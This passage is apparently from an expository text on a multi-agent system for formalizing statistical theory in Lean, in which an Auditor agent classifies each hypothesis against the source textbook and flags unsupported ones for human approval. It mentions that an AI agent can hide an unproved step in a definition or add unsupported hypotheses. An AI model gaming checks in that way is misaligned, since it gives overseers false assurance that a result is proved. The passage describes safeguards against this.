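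Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, make this reading more systematic. An AI agent called the Auditor traces every hypothesis of a main theorem to the textbook being formalized, and puts it into one of four classes:

- the book states it, and the Auditor records the quotation and page;
- the book implies it, as "has covariance matrix" implies a finite second moment;
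- only Lean needs it, for a specific technical reason;
- nothing supports it.

The system removes unsupported hypotheses by default, and a person must approve any exception. The Auditor applies the same test to definitions, because an AI agent can also hide an unproved step in a definition.

A definition in the book requires the integral of a squared error to shrink quickly. The Lean definition also requires the squared error to be integrable, which the book takes for granted. This condition belongs to the class for Lean's own needs, even though it looks like an addition. Lean assigns the value 0 to the integral of a function that isn't integrable, so without the condition, a model with an infinite error would meet the first requirement perfectly.

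Of the seven checks by Wei and colleagues, only those for unfinished proofs and for axioms are fully mechanical. The others depend at least partly on the Auditor's judgment. Tracing also compares a statement only with its source, which may be wrong, and in new research the source is the paper being tested. If someone formalized the paper on extreme events this way and added the exogeneity condition missing from its Proposition 3.3, tracing would flag the condition as unsupported, even though the result is false without it. A person would then have to work out whether the condition was unnecessary or the paper had wrongly omitted it.
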